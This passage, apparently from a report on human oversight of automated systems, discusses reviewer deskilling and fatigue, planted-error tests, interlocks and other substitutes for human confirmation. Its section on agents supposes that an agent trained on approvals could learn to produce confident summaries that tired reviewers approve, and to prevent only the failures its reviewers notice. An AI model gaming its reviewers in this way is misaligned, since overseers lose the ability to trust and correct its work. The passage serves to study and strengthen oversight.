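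An operator at a confirmation step is more like the Polish doctors, because the operator works with the machine every day. But neither study measured whether doctors caught the AI's mistakes, so we can only infer that losing unaided skill would make people worse at catching them.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, however, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such a loss "skill reallocation", because doctors practise detection less and may give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. That condition matters a great deal for confirmation, because the operator's job is to correct the machine when it is wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work with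 the AI off.

The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the AI on. That was higher than the 22.4 percent they achieved without it in the same months, but lower than the 28.4 percent they had achieved before it was introduced. A shop should therefore measure its inspectors' performance before it installs the machine. If it waits, its baseline may come from inspectors whom the machine has already made worse.

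### Agents that wear out their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this problem worse because people who approve an agent's work do less of that work themselves. They get less practice at looking for evidence and noticing mistakes, so they start to judge by surface signs, such as a fluent summary or code that passes its tests. They are then less able to judge the next piece of work.

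Training an agent to win approval may also create a feedback loop. The training rewards whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version produces more of these summaries, and reviewers check even less. An agent might also learn which failures its reviewers notice and prevent only those.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for this position but report no experiment of their own. The Claude Code experiment supports their claim about fatigue within a session, but their evidence that agents cause lasting damage is thin. It includes developers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. That study didn't measure whether people can spot a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but give no example of it happening in a deployed system.

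One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect adaptation to be hard, but they don't rule it out. Repeating a planted-error test with the same reviewers over a year or two would be a good way to find out whether they adapt.

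Their remedies are worth considering even if the damage turns out to be modest:

- Plant known errors in the agent's output, and respond to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining.
- Have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Limit the length of sessions and divide long tasks between several people.
- Give the review to someone who does not benefit from approving the output.
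- Look for review times that shrink while approvals stay constant, or that don't rise when the work gets harder.

Most of these measures work even if the reviewer doesn't notice their own decline. The last one is the easiest to defeat, because a reviewer who knows that managers are timing them can leave the window open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to rate staff. An organisation could reduce that risk by having someone outside the reviewer's chain of command keep the individual results.

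Planted errors could also help to break the feedback loop. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers should train on approvals only if they audit those approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. For instance, a developer could leave out of the training data any approvals from sessions in which the reviewer missed a planted error.

### What to do when the step fails

Suppose the shop's inspectors catch only 12 of the 60 planted cracks. The shop should first find out whether they could have caught the other 48, by giving them those parts again in an untimed test, mixed with sound ones.

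If the inspectors now find 40 of the 48 without holding many more sound parts, the cracks are detectable and the working conditions are the problem. The shop can fix the step by changing the screen, the time allowed or the way managers treat refusals. If the catch rate falls towards the end of a shift, it can send inspectors fewer parts. After any of these changes, it should repeat the test with new planted errors, since the inspectors will remember the old ones.

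If the inspectors find only five of the 48, better working conditions won't help much. The shop must give them other evidence or stop relying on them to catch these cracks. At the prices used earlier, the second examination of the 300 doubtful parts was better value than an inspector who caught half of the cracks, and these inspectors catch only a fifth. The shop should also use the second examination while it repairs a failed step, because parts keep flying in the meantime.

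Other organisations may have no second examination to use instead. The table lists the options, starting with those that keep a person in the decision. In each case, the organisation using the machine remains responsible for the result and should name someone to answer for the part described in the last column.

| Change | When it suits | What it cannot do | What the named person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
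| Repair the step | Operators find the errors under easier conditions | Reveal errors that leave no trace the operator can see | Time, training, the screen and freedom to refuse |
| Reduce the load | The catch rate falls as cases accumulate | Catch errors in cases that no longer reach a person | The rule for referring cases, and audits of the rest |
| Monitor trends | Single errors are invisible but patterns are not | Stop the first bad cases | Watching the figures and halting the machine |
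| Interlock | Engineers can define the danger in advance | Recognise a danger nobody foresaw, or allow a justified exception | The barrier's design, upkeep and any bypass |
| Reversible action | Mistakes come to light before they do lasting harm | Undo a crash or a leak of private data | Backups, and proof that they work |
| Delay | New evidence is likely to arrive in time | Help in an emergency, or if nobody looks | Looking at the evidence before time runs out |
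| Separate automated check | There are many cases and clear rules | Apply unstated rules, or catch errors that both machines share | Testing the check and handling what it blocks |

A person who is poor at judging single cases is best used to monitor trends. Gaube and colleagues call this a move from real-time to systemic oversight. The shop's scanner flags about 24 parts in an average month. If it flagged only eight, an engineer should suspect a fault, because chance alone would produce so few in about one month in 9,000. The cause might be a new coating that absorbs ultrasound. Some of that month's parts would already be in aircraft, so the engineer also needs the authority to recall them. Monthly totals would not show a smaller change, such as the scanner's misses doubling from five a year to ten.

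An interlock is the best substitute when the danger is easy to define. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and it works when there is no time to ask anyone, as the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance does. But people find ways around an interlock when it blocks legitimate work. A database that blocks all deletions during a code freeze will one day block one that the company urgently needs. The company should decide in advance who can lift the block and for how long, and record each time someone does. If people lift it every day, it is working as a confirmation step again.

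Reversible actions and delays help only if someone discovers the mistake. If no one has the job of looking for mistakes, a delay only postpones the harm. For example, someone has to notice missing data before the backup expires, or examine a sample of the rejected parts that were set aside.

A separate automated check can handle volumes that would exhaust a person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such checks for properties that don't require judgement, as a supplement to human review. An organisation that wants to use one as a replacement should give it the same planted-error test as the people it would replace, including a count of the correct actions it blocks. The test is much easier to run on software, which can go through thousands of planted errors overnight. But the check should use different evidence from the system it checks, or it will probably miss many of the same errors.

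These substitutes also work in combination. A company that lets an agent manage its servers might block deletions of customer data with an interlock, back up everything else, run an automated check on each command and have an engineer review the week's blocked commands. The engineer would make far fewer decisions than someone who approved each command, and would have time to think about each decision.

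The law sometimes limits whether an organisation can replace human confirmation. Where the AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric identification, an employer can't replace them with software, however badly they perform. If a lender removes the person from a loan decision, that decision may fall under the GDPR's limits on "solely" automated decisions. In such cases the organisation has to fix the confirmation step or stop using the automated system for that decision.
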